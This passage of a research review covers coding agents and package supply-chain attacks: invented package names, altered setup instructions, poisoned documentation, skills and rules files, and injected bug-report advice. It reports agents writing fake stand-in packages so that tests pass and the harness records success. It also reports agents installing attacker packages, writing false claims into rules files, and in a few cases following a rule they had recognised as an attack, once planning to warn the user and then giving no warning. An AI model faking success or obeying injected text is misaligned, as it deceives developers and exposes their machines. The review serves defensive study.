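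These rates also depend on the prompts. The five models used invented names in 2% to 3% of package mentions when answering questions from Stack Overflow, and in about 5% when given tasks written from package descriptions. A developer who mostly asks common questions would probably see fewer invented names than the averages suggest.

### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127, but 26 of the Python names on that list turned out to be correct import statements.

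The shared names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Although most invented names come from only one model, those names are mostly rare, and the names that come up often tend to be shared by several models. An attacker who registered one of the shared names could reach people using models from four AI companies.

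An attacker can register only some of the 104 names. Four of the npm names begin with @ember, a prefix that belongs to the organization behind the Ember framework, so nobody else can publish under it. Socket, which reviewed the npm names, considered the other 12 registrable. PyPI blocks some names and treats certain spellings as identical. Its security team said 41 names on the earlier list, less than half of the Python names there, were open to registration. It did not say which ones, and the list has since changed, so the current number is unknown.

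Churilov suggests that the models share these errors because their makers train them on much the same tutorials and documentation, some of which refer to packages by informal names. The models may also apply a real naming convention too broadly. The @ember names fit that explanation, since they refer to real parts of Ember that do not exist as separate packages. If Churilov is right, one company could train its own model to invent fewer names without much effect on other companies' models.

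### Who registers the names

The best evidence on registration comes from an accidental publication. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day Churilov uploaded it to a public repository, where it stayed public until November 7. The other 2,178 invented names in the study had never appeared anywhere. If publishing invented names attracts attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

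Churilov wrote down the comparison method before checking the registries, although only Churilov's own records confirm the date. The published names, which all five models had invented, are more prominent than most others, so comparing them with the whole unpublished group would have been unfair. The main test compared them with unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, and matched the two groups by length and frequency. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished names had been registered, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

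In the wider count, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in about six months, or 1.1%. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished names (24 of 2,178).

The 95% confidence interval for the main test runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among published names to 2.5 points more. A large effect of publication is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter, since an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple the usual rate of about 1%. If publication had doubled a name's chance of registration from 1% to 2%, there would still be about a 17% chance of finding no registrations among 87 names. Churilov calculates that a study of this size could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

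Churilov also did not announce the list, and people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. A list that circulated widely among attackers might have a different effect. The only published name that somebody registered was one of 13 that appeared in the paper itself, where more people would have seen it. One registration out of 13 is too little evidence to support a conclusion, but it is a reason not to treat the result as proof that publication is safe.

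The identities of the 25 registrants are mostly unknown. One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The publisher of another described it as a name reservation. The published name led to an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some could be attacks, but researchers and defenders also register names to stop attackers from using them, and some developers may have chosen the same plausible name for a real project.

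The 1.1% rate includes only names that were unregistered when the models produced them. Names already registered count as existing packages, regardless of what the packages contained. Churilov separately looked for names under which registries had removed malware, and found that the models suggested at least 23 of them. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malware with its own placeholders that keep attackers from reusing the names. The other 10 were on PyPI.

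These 23 names show that attackers and models sometimes produce the same name, but the attackers did not necessarily get the idea from a model. An attacker looking for a plausible variation on a popular package's name may choose one that a model is also likely to generate, and some of the malware may have been ordinary typosquatting.

### From single answers to working agents

All of these rates come from models that answered in text, without running an install command or checking a registry. If a coding agent tries to install a package that does not exist, though, the command fails and the agent can look for the right name. The agent also often needs to come up with fewer package names, because the project already lists its dependencies.

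A failed install is only a partial safeguard, because installing an invented name fails only when nobody has registered it, and in that case the mistake is harmless anyway. Checking that the package exists has the same weakness. In a test of small models in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), half of the names that a classifier flagged as suspicious were already on PyPI. Estimating the danger from slopsquatting would require knowing how often agents try to install an invented name, including the attempts they later correct.

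There is little direct evidence on how often agents make such attempts. As a control in their study of setup instructions, Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project whose code imported Celery, a well-known Python library, but whose documentation did not name the package. All seven models worked out the right name from the import statement in every run.

That result is encouraging, but the case was easy. Celery is popular, its package has the same name as its module, and the code already determined which library to use. The prompts in the other studies often left that choice to the model. A perfect score is also weak evidence against rare errors unless it comes from many runs. Even 100 runs without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, roughly what Churilov found per answered prompt.

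Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did count install attempts in *Harmless Yet Harmful*. With an ordinary skill loaded, Claude Code ran install commands for nonexistent packages in 3.33% of cases, OpenCode in 1.05% and OpenHands in 1.11%. These rates are similar to Churilov's, which suggests that working in an agent does not by itself stop a model from inventing names. But the paper's default model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, so the figures may not apply to agents that run current models.

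An earlier comparison, Park's 2025 report *Slopsquatting* for the security company Trend Micro, found a clearer benefit. In its tests, coding agents invented about half as many names as models working alone, and an agent with live search and documentation tools invented fewer still. Park ran only ten tasks, by hand, and chose the ones on which the models had done worst. Several of those tasks also told the agent to use a library that did not exist. An agent that listed such a library as a requirement was accepting a false statement in its instructions rather than inventing a name.

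An agent that learns a package is unavailable may also respond badly, by writing a stand-in for it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that required packages they had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because the packages were on a company's internal server. Agents often wrote stand-ins, which let the projects' tests pass, and the harness usually recorded a success. With the harness SetupX and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, this happened in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one.

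Matter got better results with a simpler harness that combined the rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested with it faked a package in any of 16 runs. A stand-in that the agent writes itself does not contain an attacker's code, so faking a package is less dangerous than installing a slopsquatted one. But it leaves the developer with a project that seems to work and a missing dependency that nobody has reported.

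## Experiments with altered setup instructions

An attacker who can edit a project's files does not need to wait for a model to invent a package name by mistake, because the agent reads whatever names, sources and versions the files contain. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf ran experiments on four widely used harnesses to measure how often coding agents detect that these details are wrong.

### Nine pairings and twelve scenarios

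Bagmar and Saraf built small Python projects with working code and put one attack in each. They told every agent that the user had just copied the project, and asked it to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module could be imported. The request did not mention security.

The experiments covered nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor ran in its automatic mode, which picks a model for each request, so the models that produced its results are unknown.

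The twelve scenarios fall into five classes:

- Six involve wrong names: an obvious misspelling in the README, a misspelling in the manifest, a misspelling with a reassuring explanation, a plausible variant that usually differs from the real name only in a hyphen or dot, a README that contradicts the manifest, and a manifest with 377 misspellings.
- Three involve untrusted package sources: dependency confusion, a README that directs the agent to an attacker's server, and an extra source listed inside the requirements file. The server scenario had two versions, one with a server on the developer's own machine and one with an external server.
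- One involves releases with published security flaws.
- One involves a build file that loads altered package manager settings.
- One involves an error message that recommends installing a package.

Five of the scenarios used ten packages with three runs each, for 30 runs per pairing. The others used a single project and ran it ten times. The total across all nine pairings was 2,070 runs.

Bagmar and Saraf also gave the agents some control projects that contained no attack. Every agent installed the right packages and raised no false alarms, so the agents that caught attacks were not suspicious of every project. There were too few controls to estimate how often an agent would object to an unusual but legitimate setup, such as a company's private package server.

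### Warnings that come after the install

An agent got credit for catching an attack only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install-then-flag" for cases where the agent installs the package and warns the user afterward. They count these as failures because install-time code has already run by then. They scored runs mainly from the commands the agent issued and the packages that ended up on the machine. A language model helped judge runs only where the evidence conflicted.

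In the scenarios that covered 40 package names, agents tried to install the wrong name in 91 runs and flagged the problem afterward in 68 of them. Nobody had registered the wrong names, so the installs failed with an error that the package did not exist, which was a strong hint that the name was wrong. If an attacker had registered the names, the installs would have succeeded, and agents might not have given many of the 68 warnings.

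The rule is harsher on vulnerable versions. An old release with a published flaw usually does no harm during installation, so a developer who hears about the flaw afterward still has time to upgrade. Opus 4.8 installed the vulnerable version and then named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In the other seven pairings, the model never mentioned it. All nine pairings score zero, although Opus's warnings would have been useful. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this difference and report the late warnings separately.

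In an independent experiment, *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put data-stealing code into 20 real projects and gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four kinds of task, in 1,920 runs. When the task was to install and build the project, the theft succeeded 24.9% of the time. Security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning again came too late.

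### Results by class

The totals below add up Bagmar and Saraf's results for all nine pairings, and the last column gives the worst and best pairing:

| Attack | Caught before install | Range across pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, in README or manifest | 538 of 540 | 59/60 to 60/60 |
| Plausible spelling variant | 217 of 270 | 2/30 to 30/30 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 | 13/30 to 30/30 |
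| 377 misspellings in one manifest | 44 of 90 | 0/10 to 10/10 |
| Untrusted source (four versions) | 127 of 360 | 1/40 to 40/40 |
| Altered package manager settings | 30 of 90 | 0/10 to 10/10 |
| Known-vulnerable version | 0 of 270 | 0/30 in all nine |
| Install suggestion in an error message | 90 of 90 | 10/10 in all nine |

The totals depend on which pairings the researchers included, so they are not estimates of how often agents in general catch these attacks.

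Agents caught nearly all obvious misspellings, and in all 90 runs they handled a README that contradicted the manifest. They had more trouble with plausible variants, which Cursor tried to install in 28 of 30 runs, though Opus never did in either harness. Each of the ten variants fooled at least one pairing of model and harness, so the problem was not limited to one package. In Claude Code, Haiku caught the variant in 23 of 30 runs and the more capable Sonnet in 19. Bagmar and Saraf take this as a sign that safety does not rise with capability, but a gap of four runs could easily be due to chance.

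Opus in Claude Code caught all 40 attacks that used an untrusted source. The other eight pairings together caught 87 of 320. They did best on dependency confusion, which every Claude Code and Copilot CLI pairing caught in all ten runs. In that scenario, the project needed an extra source for a private package available nowhere else. The same source also offered a fake copy of a common testing tool with a very high version number, so pip selected it over the real one. The Codex models and Cursor mostly installed the fake.

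The scoring is inconsistent when an agent avoids the bad package by luck. Bagmar and Saraf report that agents that split the dependency confusion install into separate commands did so to prevent version conflicts, not because they suspected an attack. Avoiding the package this way seems to count as a catch under the stated rule. In the scenario with altered settings, however, Sonnet in Copilot CLI scored 0/10 even though the bad package sometimes failed to install, because the agent had wrongly assumed that the server was offline.

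Ten runs also show very little when the results are mixed. GPT-5.3-codex caught the extra source in the requirements file in 6 of 10 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to tell whether the pairing catches the attack more often than it misses it. Even 10/10 is compatible with a true rate of about 72%, and 0/10 with about 28%.

These intervals cover only variation between repeated runs of one project. Each source scenario used a single example, so a different package, server or README might have given a different rate. The results for names are broader because they cover 40 packages.

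No agent refused to install a vulnerable version. Bagmar and Saraf used ten popular packages and checked beforehand that each old release still installed and ran, so agents would not need to upgrade for compatibility. The models could describe the security flaws when asked directly, but nothing in a routine setup prompted them to check for flaws. In a later test, a prompt about versions made Sonnet refuse.

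The perfect score on error messages is less impressive than it looks because the message often did not appear in Codex. It was supposed to appear when the project failed to import a certain module, but the project already contained a module with that name, so the import often succeeded. Agents that did consider the message noticed that no manifest listed the recommended package and that the project already had the module.

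### The same model in a different harness

The largest differences appeared when Bagmar and Saraf kept the model and the project the same and changed only the harness:

| Model and attack | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, server on the developer's own machine | 10/10 | 9/30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, external server | 0/10 | 10/10 |

If the harness made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance about once in 9,000 experiments for Opus and once in 90,000 for Sonnet.

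*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that comparing harnesses requires knowing how much results vary when the same setup is rerun. The paper measures success on programming tasks, but the same reasoning applies to security. The Opus comparison happens to include such a rerun. Opus in Copilot CLI caught the local server in 1 of 10 runs in the main experiment and in 9 of 30 in the dedicated comparison. Chance can easily explain the difference between those two results, but not the gap between either of them and 10 of 10.

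Neither harness was safer overall. Sonnet caught the altered settings in all ten Claude Code runs and in none of the Copilot CLI runs, but on the two harder kinds of wrong name, it caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf say that Claude Code ran the README's install line directly, while Copilot CLI first rewrote a manifest.

The local server was an ambiguous test, because developers often run legitimate package servers on their own machines. Bagmar and Saraf also ran this scenario with security prompts, but excluded it from their analysis of those prompts for that reason. When Opus refused to install the package, it had usually downloaded and unpacked it first and found code that searched for credentials. Its perfect score in Claude Code therefore reflects inspection of the package's contents, and doesn't establish that Opus rejects unfamiliar sources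 in general.

It is also unclear which part of the harness caused each result. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the Opus result to Claude Code's pause before running a command, and the Sonnet result to Copilot CLI's security-oriented system prompt. But the two harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and permissions, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

The explanation based on a pause is especially doubtful because these runs were non-interactive, so nobody was there to approve or reject a command. Bagmar and Saraf don't explain how the pause worked in that case. According to Anthropic's documentation, from version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs with no permission mode set deny any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance, but the study used the older version 2.1.170.

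*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) later tested an approval step more directly by comparing two harnesses that differed only in whether the agent had to request approval before each command. Agents opened information about the software's origin before installing it in 3 of 960 runs with the approval step and in 6 of 960 without it. This result doesn't support the idea that a pause makes agents more careful, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the behavior was too rare for a meaningful comparison and a script granted every request. The experiment also didn't present the agents with a malicious package.

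Other studies support the broader finding that safety depends on the combination of model and harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the harness could alter the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold, and that the safest model in one harness was not always the safest in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness had a larger effect on the safety of stronger models. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode.

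The exact scores from June 2026 are weak evidence of how a current pairing of model and harness would handle the same project, because a change to either can alter the result. Newer models, such as Opus 5.5, have replaced the strongest ones in the study, and harnesses change even faster. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day.

### npm and Cargo

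Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks on JavaScript and Rust projects, using Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. On npm, Opus caught a misspelled package in every run, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment.

On Cargo, all three models received credit for catching a misspelled package name, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected it only after the build failed because the package did not exist. In the Python tests, trying to install a nonexistent package counted as a failure even if the agent corrected the name later. By that stricter rule, only Opus would have clearly succeeded on Cargo.

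For the untrusted sources, Bagmar and Saraf set up servers that offered altered copies of well-known packages, with install-time code that recorded the names of environment variables. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed these copies silently every time. Opus refused only the npm package from an external server. It installed the npm package from a local server and the Cargo package, then warned the user.

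Bagmar and Saraf write that this result "mirrors Python exactly", but Opus in Claude Code caught the local server in all ten Python runs. The replication does confirm that most of the models also accept untrusted sources outside Python, but it suggests that Opus's strong record on Python does not fully carry over. Since version 12, npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts by default, so current versions would stop the code in the npm test from running during installation, though the altered package would still end up on disk.

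In a separate experiment, Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to create a new project and install a specific vulnerable release, with 20 releases each for Python, npm and Cargo. Both models installed all of them. Neither model mentioned a vulnerability in the Python or Cargo releases, whose installers print no advisories. The npm installer does print them, and Opus passed them on to the user in all 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in one.

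Bagmar and Saraf conclude that models don't mention flaws partly because the installers give no warning. That fits the npm result, but it doesn't explain why Opus named flaws in 28 of 30 Python setup runs, where the installer also gave no warning. The separate experiment differed in other ways: the user asked for a specific version, so Opus may have deferred to that choice, and the flaws came from advisories compiled in 2026, so some may have been too recent for the model to know.

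### Why agents catch names more often than sources

Bagmar and Saraf hypothesize that the cause lies in the models' training, though they did not examine any training data. They reason that security advisories often discuss misspelled package names, whereas extra package sources are a routine feature that attackers seldom abuse. A model would therefore learn to be suspicious of misspelled names but accept extra sources.

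Some evidence suggests that agents see extra package sources as routine. A search of GitHub found the setting that adds a source in more than 5,500 README files, and PyTorch's own package server appears in more than 10,000 requirements files. In the scenario with altered settings, Haiku often quoted the suspicious lines and described them as internal company infrastructure.

The idea that agents recognize well-known misspellings has less support. Bagmar and Saraf invented the wrong names in the 40-package test, and none existed on PyPI, so most had probably never appeared in an advisory. An agent that knows the correct name can spot such a mistake without having seen it before.

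Agents can miss a misspelled package name even when they know the correct one. Misspellings with a reassuring explanation fooled Cursor in 17 of 30 runs and Sonnet in Claude Code in 12 of 30, while plain misspellings in a README fooled each only once. The affected packages included FastAPI, one of the best-known Python libraries. The two scenarios used different packages, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. In every run, Haiku, GPT-5.3-codex and Cursor also missed the manifest with 377 misspellings, although all three caught nearly every obvious misspelling that appeared alone.

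The harness results are hard to explain by training alone. Sonnet accepted the external server in every Claude Code run and rejected it in every Copilot CLI run, though its training was the same in both. It could therefore recognize the danger, but did so only in Copilot CLI.

The task given to an agent can also affect whether an attack succeeds. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to run a project's tests, the theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs, compared with 24.9% when they asked agents to set up the project. The gap remained when they counted only runs in which the agent had read the malicious file. They argue that agents examine configuration files during setup but treat test files as code they are supposed to run. The malicious code was in different files for the two tasks, so the choice of files may explain some of the gap.

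Together, these results suggest that to catch a problem, an agent must know enough to recognize it, look at the relevant detail, and consider that the detail could be wrong. Training probably affects the last two, but so do the harness and the task.

### Injected commands and human reviewers

In the earlier study *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) created ReadSecBench, a collection of 500 real README files with added steps that instruct the agent to send a private file to someone else. These steps are closer to explicit malicious commands than to planted claims.

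Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, still sent the file in up to 85% of runs. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports this figure alongside a list of models from several companies, but the figure applies only to the Claude agent. Kao and colleagues tested four other models in a simulation and counted how often each called a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%.

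These figures are not comparable with Bagmar and Saraf's. Sonnet 3.7 is much older than the models they tested. Kao and colleagues also counted an attack as unsuccessful if the agent ignored the step or uploaded the wrong file, so an 85% success rate does not mean that the agent detected the other 15% of attacks.

The study is more useful for its findings about people, whom Bagmar and Saraf did not test. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people from a European university to review three altered README files each and point out sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. The request did not mention security because the researchers wanted to see what people would notice unprompted.

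The participants did not identify the malicious instructions in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews they said nothing about the inserted text, in 18 they commented only on grammar or awkward wording, and in the other three they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

But the participants were editing a document and had no reason to consider what the commands would do to their own computers. A developer about to run those commands might read them more carefully, or might approve them out of habit, as Claude Code users do with most permission prompts. To measure the difference between agents and people, researchers would have to give developers the same altered projects and ask them to complete the installation.

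## Experiments with false claims about libraries

In the setup experiments, the project already needed a particular package, and the attacker changed its name, source or version. Other researchers have tested the earlier choice of which library to use. They give a model or agent an ordinary programming task along with text that recommends the attacker's package over a well-known one.

The results depend heavily on whether success means that a model names the attacker's package in its answer, writes it into code or a manifest, or installs it. Naming the package does no damage unless somebody acts on the suggestion. Writing it into a manifest is more dangerous because the next routine install will fetch it, but the attacker's code can't run until somebody installs the package. Even an import statement may not show which package somebody would need to install. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library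 Imports?* (2025) attributes most unresolved library references in models' code to mismatched import and package names.

### Requests and forum answers

An attacker rarely controls the user's request, but users can introduce a false claim themselves by copying a wrong library name from a tutorial or misremembering one. There is little evidence on how agents handle such requests. Only a few of Park's tests named a nonexistent library, and Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to install vulnerable releases of real packages. Neither experiment shows how often a current agent would accept a made-up library because the user asked for it.

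Agents have good reason to defer to the user, who may want an unusual library for reasons the agent can't see. This makes experiments hard to interpret when the user vouches for somebody else's text. In *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards*, Pelaseyed (2026), a co-founder of the AI security company Superagent, describes giving a coding agent a screenshot of a fake Stack Overflow page and asking it to implement the solution. On the page, an accepted, upvoted answer from a high-reputation account recommended a malicious package. The agent followed the advice, and Pelaseyed concludes that agents trust authority.

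This is a single demonstration by a vendor. Pelaseyed doesn't name the model, say how many attempts it took, or compare the page with an answer without the votes and reputation score. The agent may have followed the advice only because the user had told it to.

### Retrieved documentation

Models' knowledge of libraries goes out of date, so many systems search documents for each question and add the best matches to the prompt, which can reduce mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared direct prompting with a system that looks up documentation and checks the resulting code. On 300 tasks with five models, the system's code referred to fewer nonexistent libraries, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documentation from that of the checks.

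*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested what happens when some of the documentation is false. It assumed an attacker who can add documents to the collection but can't alter existing ones, inspect the model or see users' exact questions. The model normally received the ten best-matching documents for each question. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement. The study assumed, but didn't test, that a user would then run the code, see an error about a missing module and install the package.

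Results varied widely by programming language and model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported the attacker's package in 0% to 33% of answers for Python libraries, 5% to 14% for JavaScript and 50% to 96% for Rust. For matplotlib, only one of the six target models exceeded 50%, although the paper's summary reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib. GPT-4o mini imported the false version in 68% of answers and GPT-4 Turbo in 3%. All six models are now old, and an optimization program had produced the planted text. When the planted text was a plain recommendation instead, GPT-4o mini's rates ranged from 0% to 29%.

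Ye and colleagues suggest that JavaScript did better because it has more flexible ways of importing code. But the models also received fewer false documents for JavaScript, about two of the ten for each question, compared with four to nine for Python and Rust. That difference may partly explain the lower success rate.

In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) tested an agent that could write files. Context Hub is an open-source tool that supplies coding agents with documentation from volunteers. An attacker would need a maintainer to accept a false document, which may not be difficult. Shmueli reports that the project merged documentation changes within hours while leaving security fixes unreviewed, and Bagmar and Saraf say that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically.

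Shmueli wrote false guides to two financial services, Plaid and Stripe, and served them from a local copy of the tool. Each guide called for a nonexistent package and told the agent to make it a project standard in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's rules file. Claude Code built 240 projects from these guides, using three Claude models:

| Model | Wrote the package into manifest and code | Wrote the package into the rules file | Warned the user |
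|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Opus never added the package to the manifest or the code, but in 15 runs it wrote the false claim into the rules file, where later sessions would read it as an instruction. Some Sonnet runs warned about the package and still added it to the manifest, so a warning was not a reliable sign of safety. Opus warned more often with more reasoning effort (14 of 20 runs at the highest setting, 5 of 20 at the lowest), but it did not change the rules file less often.

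Shmueli checked the files and the agent's replies but did not test installation. The system prompt told the agent to always consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps it found there, so the rates apply to a source the developer had already endorsed. Shmueli develops a competing product, though the post gives the results for every combination of model, service and effort setting.

### Skills

The harness loads a skill as guidance for the task, so the skill doesn't have to compete with other search results for the agent's attention. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who publishes an altered skill but has no control over the model, the registry or the user's prompt. They tested five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They counted an attempt as successful if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement, an install command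 or a manifest entry. This measure doesn't distinguish between suggesting a package and writing it into a project, and the experiment did not test installation.

When the skill contained a plain recommendation of the package, the models used it in 1.5% to 87.5% of answers. With optimized text, the range was 21% to 100%. Liu and colleagues call the optimized results an upper bound because they tuned the text only for success, without requiring it to look innocent. The rate also depended on the task. With the plain recommendation, the largest model used the package in 87.5% of answers on one set of prompts and 16.7% on another.

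The models resisted misspellings better than other false names. When a skill plainly recommended a misspelling of requests, a popular Python library, the five models used it in 0% to 14% of answers. Four of them accepted a meaningless string of letters more often, in 34% to 47% of answers. Liu and colleagues think the models treated the misspelling as a typo and corrected it. Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern, and Bagmar and Saraf found that agents catch nearly all obvious misspellings. But the optimized text raised use of the misspelling to between 61% and 100% of answers.

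Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, distinguished between writing harmful code and running it. They tested 1,070 malicious skills, which contained harmful code in their examples and configuration templates, in eight pairings of harness and model. Each test began after the agent had loaded the skill. Few of the attacks concerned the choice of library. Nearly half interfered with the supply of packages, for example by redirecting the package manager to another source, and most of the others stole data or took control of the machine.

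Bagmar and Saraf cite a success rate of 11.6% to 33.5%, which counts every case where the agent wrote the harmful code, whether or not the agent ran it. Agents ran it in 2.3% to 27.1% of cases. Explicit instructions never succeeded in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, but that combination ran the skills' code in only 2.3% of cases, so the skills' advantage over explicit instructions is smaller than the cited range suggests.

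Technical failures also distort the range. The 11.6% comes from Codex with GPT-5.4, where 61% of runs ended in errors such as timeouts. In the 417 runs without an error, the agent wrote or ran the harmful code 29.7% of the time, so this pairing was not the safest.

Sonnet ran the harmful code from 25 skills in Claude Code and from 115 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Of those 115, it had refused only five in Claude Code, and for at least 78 it had written the harmful code there without running it, so a study that counted only written code would have missed most of the difference between the two harnesses.

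Only one skill's code ran with all three models that Qu and colleagues tested in Claude Code. The skill added an outside package source to pip's settings. Most agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments also accepted this kind of change.

### Rules files

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the whole sequence from reading a claim to running the package. The researchers assumed that a user downloads a rules file from a public collection, and that an attacker has added a rule to replace a popular library with another package. They built working substitutes that printed a harmless message when used, hosted them on a private copy of PyPI, and switched off the harnesses' confirmation prompts.

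They measured how often the finished code imported the substitute, and how often it also ran successfully and used the substitute. Five open models in OpenHands averaged 79% on the first measure and 68% on the second. GPT-5.5 in the same harness imported the substitute in 39% to 98% of tasks, depending on the library. The range was 69% to 98% for Cursor and 31% to 59% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

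Running the substitute requires installing it, but Wang and colleagues did not count installations separately. If an agent installed the package and then wrote code that crashed, they counted the attempt as a failure, even though any install-time code would already have run.

Wang and colleagues examined Claude Code's behavior most closely in 87 tasks that called for NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The agent accepted the false rule at first in 60 tasks, refused it out of suspicion in 16, and ignored it in 11. In 27 of the 60, the finished code used the substitute. In the other 33, the agent wrote code that imported the substitute, found that the package was missing, and went back to NumPy without trying to install it. Those 33 mistakes did no harm only because the package was not already on the machine. The researchers had deliberately left it uninstalled, since installing it beforehand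 would have made the attack easier.

In three of the 27 successful cases, the agent recognized the rule as an attack and followed it anyway. In one of these, it planned to warn the user but then told them to install the package and gave no warning.

The attack worked much less well on existing projects. In 43 tasks that involved reorganizing real code, the agents imported the substitute in 18.6% and ran it in 16.3%. Wang and colleagues think the larger amount of surrounding code weakened the rule's influence. The existing files already imported the genuine libraries, which may have encouraged the agents to keep using them. These tasks resemble everyday development more than writing a new file does, so the lower figures are probably a better indication of how well the attack would work on established projects.

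More capable models were generally more vulnerable within OpenHands, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those models following instructions more faithfully. Shmueli found the reverse among three Claude models, with Opus resisting best. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of text, so neither supports a general rule about capability.

### Authority, repetition and position

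None of these experiments varied apparent authority on its own. Qu and colleagues combined several kinds of disguise, including false claims of official approval, and did not test them separately. The best evidence on the effect of authority comes from the Claude Code tasks, where the agent's reasoning cited the rules file as the reason for using the substitute in 22 of the 27 successful cases. This suggests the file's status mattered, but a model's stated reason is not always what determined its choice. A proper test would present the same claim with and without the signs of authority.

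Models seem to accept false library names even when the names don't sound trustworthy. Ye and colleagues tried five false names for seaborn, a Python charting library. Averaged across the six target models, a name containing the word "malware" was imported most often, in 38% of answers. The other four names, which suggested things like safety or a newer version, averaged 17% to 30%. The test used only about 15 questions, so the ranking could be due to chance, but an alarming name clearly did not stop the models from importing it.

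When Wang and colleagues repeated one plain sentence several times in the rules-file study, the five open models imported the substitute in about 14% of tasks on average, compared with 79% for the optimized text. The researchers did not test the sentence without repetition, so it is unknown how much repetition helped, if at all.

Agreement between several documents could matter more than repetition within one, but the evidence is unclear. Ye and colleagues found that success began to rise once about 3% of the documents on matplotlib were false. Adding false documents makes the model more likely to see at least one, but also more likely to see several that agree, and the experiment can't separate these effects. When the researchers let the model read more search results, it received more false documents, but success did not reliably increase.

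The position of a claim within a file made little difference. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash in the OpenCode harness, Wang and colleagues put the false rule at the beginning, middle or end of the rules file. The agent imported the substitute in 83%, 74% and 77% of tasks, respectively, and the code ran and used the substitute in 49%, 47% and 49%. The length of the surrounding text sometimes mattered more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a longer skill reduced the success rate from 94% to 58% for a model with 14 billion parameters, but only from 100% to 94% for the largest model.

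It remains unknown whether false claims mislead agents more often in a rules file than in a skill, a retrieved document or a forum answer. None of these studies tested the same claim in each place on the same agent. They used different models, harnesses, wording and measures of success, so the high rates for rules files may be due as much to the optimized text as to where it appeared.

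## Experiments with false claims about security practice and code conventions

A false claim can lead an agent to write insecure code even when every package in the project is genuine. The agent might skip a check on user input, store passwords in a weak form, or approve a change that removes a safeguard. These choices are harder to score than package choices, which researchers can score by checking the manifest for the attacker's package. Insecure code can look normal and work correctly until somebody attacks it. Researchers have to run a known attack against the code, or have a person, a scanner or another model judge it, and all of these methods produce some errors. The evidence is thinner than for packages partly for this reason, and partly because few experiments test a plainly false statement about which practice is secure. Most use flawed code or misleading descriptions of code.

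### Bug reports that suggest insecure code

Agents often start work from a bug report, which a stranger may have written. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (2026), Peng, Song and colleagues added advice to reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the fixes. The advice was written to sound like a helpful developer's, and it presented an insecure practice as useful for something like debugging. They gave the altered reports to four models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2) in three harnesses. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the project's tests and contained the chosen weakness.

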